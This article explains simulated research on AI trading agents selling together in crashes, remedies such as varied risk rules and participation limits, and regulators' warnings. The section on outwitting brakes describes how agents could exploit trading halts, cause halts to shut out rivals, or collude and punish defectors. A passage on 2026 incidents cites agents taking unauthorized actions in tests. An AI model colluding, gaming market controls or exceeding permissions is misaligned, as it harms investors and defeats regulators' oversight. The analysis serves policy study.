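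### Why more providers made no difference

The clients' views in the main version were equivalent to about two independent views under the effective-number formula. Perfect variety among providers would raise this number only to 3.5, because the models have so much in common. Yet extreme selling did not increase with concentration, even when Kohli compared fully independent views with views from a single provider.

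An agent that favors one stock usually sells another to buy it. If a million agents make the same trade, one price rises and the other falls, but the market as a whole barely moves. For the whole market to fall, agents have to cut their total stock holdings, and in the simulation they did so mainly because of the risk rules. Clients of different providers had the same rules and the same volatility estimate, so their agents sold together even when their models disagreed.

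Having more providers did help when false information reached only one of them. Kohli gave one provider's agents falsely pessimistic information for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05 percent when that provider served 80 percent of clients, but by only 0.19 percent when it served 10 percent. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 or 1.3 percent, however many providers there were.

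Kohli's result therefore depends on the simulated agents starting with a fixed share in stocks and mostly choosing between companies. If a real model wrongly concluded that its clients should get out of the stock market, the damage would depend on how many clients it served, as it did with the false information. Kohli also recommends variety among models to reduce crowding into individual stocks, but in these runs ten equal providers reduced that crowding by at most 5 percent.

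### What reduced the selling

Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated prices and clients, with agents managing 5 percent of the market. The welfare column shows the change in the guaranteed annual return that clients would accept in place of their risky one. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Change | Extreme selling | Client welfare, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
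| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 | +0.03 ± 0.22 |
| Much more personal views | +6% ± 3 | +0.41 ± 0.13 |
| Large random errors added to views | +12% ± 4 | −2.26 ± 0.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +0.40 ± 0.13 |
| Varied settings for risk rules | −52% ± 6 | −0.02 ± 0.28 |
| Participation limit | −35% ± 4 | 0.00 ± 0.21 |
| Spread trades, varied settings and limit together | −63% ± 4 | +0.36 ± 0.34 |

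The participation limit applies to all the agents together. Once their trades pass 20 percent of a normal day's volume, it caps them at 10 percent. It took effect on 14.6 percent of days when used alone, but on only 0.7 percent when combined with the other two changes. The combination reduced extreme selling by 59 to 70 percent under 14 other sets of assumptions. Its effect on client welfare in those runs was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

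The remedy that works best depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent used a volatility target, varying their settings cut extreme selling by 65 percent, while slowing their trading cut it by only 19 percent. All the agents see the same rise in volatility, and trading more slowly does not change that signal. When every agent used a drawdown control, slower trading cut extreme selling by 34 percent, while varied settings had no clear effect. Clients with drawdown controls already sell at different times because they hold different proportions of stocks. A client with 90 percent in stocks loses 15 percent of the portfolio when the market falls about 17 percent, while a client with 30 percent in stocks loses that much only when the market falls 50 percent.

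The volatility targets lack this natural variety. A client with 60 percent in stocks has a target of 12 percent and a client with 30 percent has a target of 6 percent, so both reach their limits when the market's volatility passes about 20 percent a year. Real companies would probably have chosen somewhat different settings already, as the insured funds of 1987 did, so using such uniform targets probably exaggerates the benefit of varying them.

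Spreading trades over several days risks letting other traders sell first, as they did in October 1987 ahead of the portfolio insurers' backlog. Kohli acknowledges that the simulation has no traders who anticipate the agents' sales. Such traders could make slow selling more expensive for clients, or they could help by having money ready to buy.

### An early warning from total trades

Ordinary market statistics gave little sign of the danger. In one simulated decade, annual volatility was 19.5 percent with no agents and 19.7 percent when agents managed 15 percent of the market. Kohli therefore proposes a fragility index that a regulator could calculate from the agents' combined trades:

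fragility = *Y* × *σ* × √*q* / (1 − gain)

Here *Y* is an estimate of price impact, *σ* is the market's daily volatility, and *q* is the typical daily swing in the agents' combined trades, as a share of market volume. The last term is the feedback gain. The index is high when agents make large trades in the same direction, prices are already unsteady, and each fall leads to more selling.

To test the index, Kohli created 240 simulated markets with different settings and ran each for five years. He used the index from the first half of each run to predict extreme selling in the second half. In the 80 markets that Kohli held out for testing, the index explained 56 percent of the variation in extreme selling. The share of the market managed by agents explained 23 percent, and provider concentration explained none. The index's average error was 0.39 percentage points, which is large compared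 with a typical value of 0.87.

The predictions were no worse without the feedback gain. As in the Bank of England's exercise with 50 firms, the trouble came mainly from many sales at once, not from a spiral. That result depends on how price impact grows with the size of a sale, which economists also dispute for 1987. Kohli assumed that impact grows with the square root of the sale's size. When impact was proportional to size and every agent had risk rules, extreme selling rose from 3.1 to 10.5 percent as the agents' share of the market grew from 5 to 20 percent.

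The test was also easier than a regulator's job would be, because adoption and rules stayed constant within each run. Portfolio insurance spread so quickly that an index based on the previous two and a half years would have lagged behind its actual use.

A regulator would need figures from every platform, but not any client's records. Each platform could add up its clients' trades, and the regulator would see only the market-wide total with some random noise added. A participation limit worked as well on the noisy total as on the exact one when there were ten million clients, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit needlessly on many days.

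### What the simulation can establish

A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible and which settings it depends on. Kohli shows that agents with varied models can still sell together if their risk rules are the same, a useful counterexample to the idea that buying from more AI companies is enough to prevent this.

Kohli's simulation cannot show how large the effect would be in a real market. Its agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, which may respond to the wording of a prompt or to what they expect other agents to do. The simulated market also contains no bonds or small-company shares, whose prices can move much further when many people sell.

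Kohli also replayed seven real crises with agents managing 10 percent of the market. The agents deepened the market's fall in 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three remedies in place. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the low 1.5 points shallower because they sold early and began buying back before the bottom. However, the replay keeps everyone else's behavior as it was, and a market 8.6 points lower might have led other investors to sell or central banks to act sooner.

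### The Bank of England's warnings, and what has happened so far

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in May 2024 that "deep trading agents" might collude without detection or amplify shocks, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. He warned again in November 2026 that such agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). In the same month Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised concerns about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market* (2026).

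In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (Breeden 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off.

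That June, Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. In a project called Logos with the BIS and Germany's central bank, the Bank was experimenting with simulations to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She listed market-wide brakes as a question for this research, but did not commit the Bank to introducing them. Such brakes might limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". Another question was whether an agent's objectives could include public policy goals. Evaluators have tried this kind of wider specification in simulated fisheries.

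Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80 percent used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures count firms, so they don't measure how much money the agents control.

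On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". The best-known incidents of 2026 were breaches of computer security. In one set of tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to Business Quarter, the committee thought that important financial functions still made limited use of agents, but that harm could arise even if every agent worked as intended.

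The committee also reported that hedge funds selling to reduce their borrowing appeared to have pushed up the yields on French government bonds. Many of these funds followed similar strategies, as the funds of August 2007 had, so this danger can arise without AI agents.

### Could agents outwit the brakes?

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier doubts that brakes would work as well against AI agents as they have against people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), he considers a future in which agents can predict how people will act but people cannot predict the agents, and argues that circuit breakers and kill switches would then be "partly an illusion".

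A trading halt follows a published rule, so an agent could learn to exploit it. The agent might sell just before the trigger, cause a halt to shut out its rivals, or prepare for the reopening. A kill switch that turned off all AI trading could do more harm. Investors would lose half-completed hedges, and others would face sudden demands for cash. Automated market makers also supply most of the market's buying and selling, and people could not quickly replace them.

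Brunnermeier himself calls his analysis speculative, says it concerns extreme scenarios, and accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes. The trading halts of March 2020 did no obvious harm.

Causing a halt deliberately would also be expensive. An agent would have to push the S&P 500 down 7 percent, and it could lose heavily if prices recovered. But the cost would fall if other agents followed mechanical rules. With a feedback gain of 0.5, a push of 3.5 percent would be enough, because the other agents' selling would add the other 3.5 percent. Varied risk rules would therefore make a circuit breaker harder to exploit.

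Brunnermeier's main proposal is to divide the market into two venues, one for fast trading by AI agents and one for slower, simpler orders. If the first failed, regulators could turn it off and let essential trading move to the second, which would make a kill switch more credible. However, the split would make it harder to match buyers and sellers in normal times. Arbitrage could also carry selling from one venue to the other, as it did between Chicago and New York in 1987, unless the boundary was strict.

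He has more confidence in randomness, but mostly as a rule for central banks. Agents would discover any hidden pattern in how a central bank rescues markets, so he thinks the only ambiguity that would survive is "genuine randomization within announced bounds". For trading, he suggests that exchanges match orders at random times to make it harder for colluding agents to spot and punish one that stops colluding.

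Random trading halts are another option, but their benefit is less certain. If a halt could come at any fall between 6 and 8 percent, an agent could not time its sales for just before the halt. But cautious investors might then start selling after a 5 percent fall.

### What each remedy needs and costs

When no test has identified the danger, a remedy is more useful if it needs little information about the agents. The costs of remedies also fall on different people, and an average can hide those costs.

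| Remedy | What someone has to know in advance | Cost to an individual user |
|---|---|---|
| More providers | Which model each product really runs on | Possibly a less accurate model |
| Varied rule settings | Which rules agents use, and what range suits each client | Selling earlier or later than a similar client |
| Spreading trades over days | How quickly buyers can absorb the sales | A worse price if the market keeps falling |
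| Participation limit | The agents' combined trades that day | An unfinished sale during a crisis |
| Market-wide halt | Only the level of the index | No trading for a short time |
| Kill switch | Which orders come from AI, and who could replace them | A hedge left half finished |
| Separate venues | Which orders come from AI | Worse prices in normal times |

A market-wide halt needs the least information, but it acts late. The extreme selling in Kohli's main version was 1.41 percent, far below the 7 percent market fall that triggers a halt, so no halt would occur unless other causes had already pushed the market down.

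A participation limit can take effect earlier, but only if competing platforms report their trades every day and someone has authority over all of them. It also needs rules for whose sales go first. Without an exception, a client who needs cash for a house would wait alongside one whose agent is only reducing risk.

Varied settings are easier to introduce because a provider can vary them among its own clients without knowing what its competitors do. If one provider serves most clients, this could spread out much of the selling. When one company holds back alone, its clients usually lose by it, but Kohli found that varied settings caused no measurable loss to clients on average. Individual clients could still object. Two people with the same savings and tolerance for risk would have different rules, and after a crash one of them would have lost more only because the provider wanted their agents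 to sell on different days.
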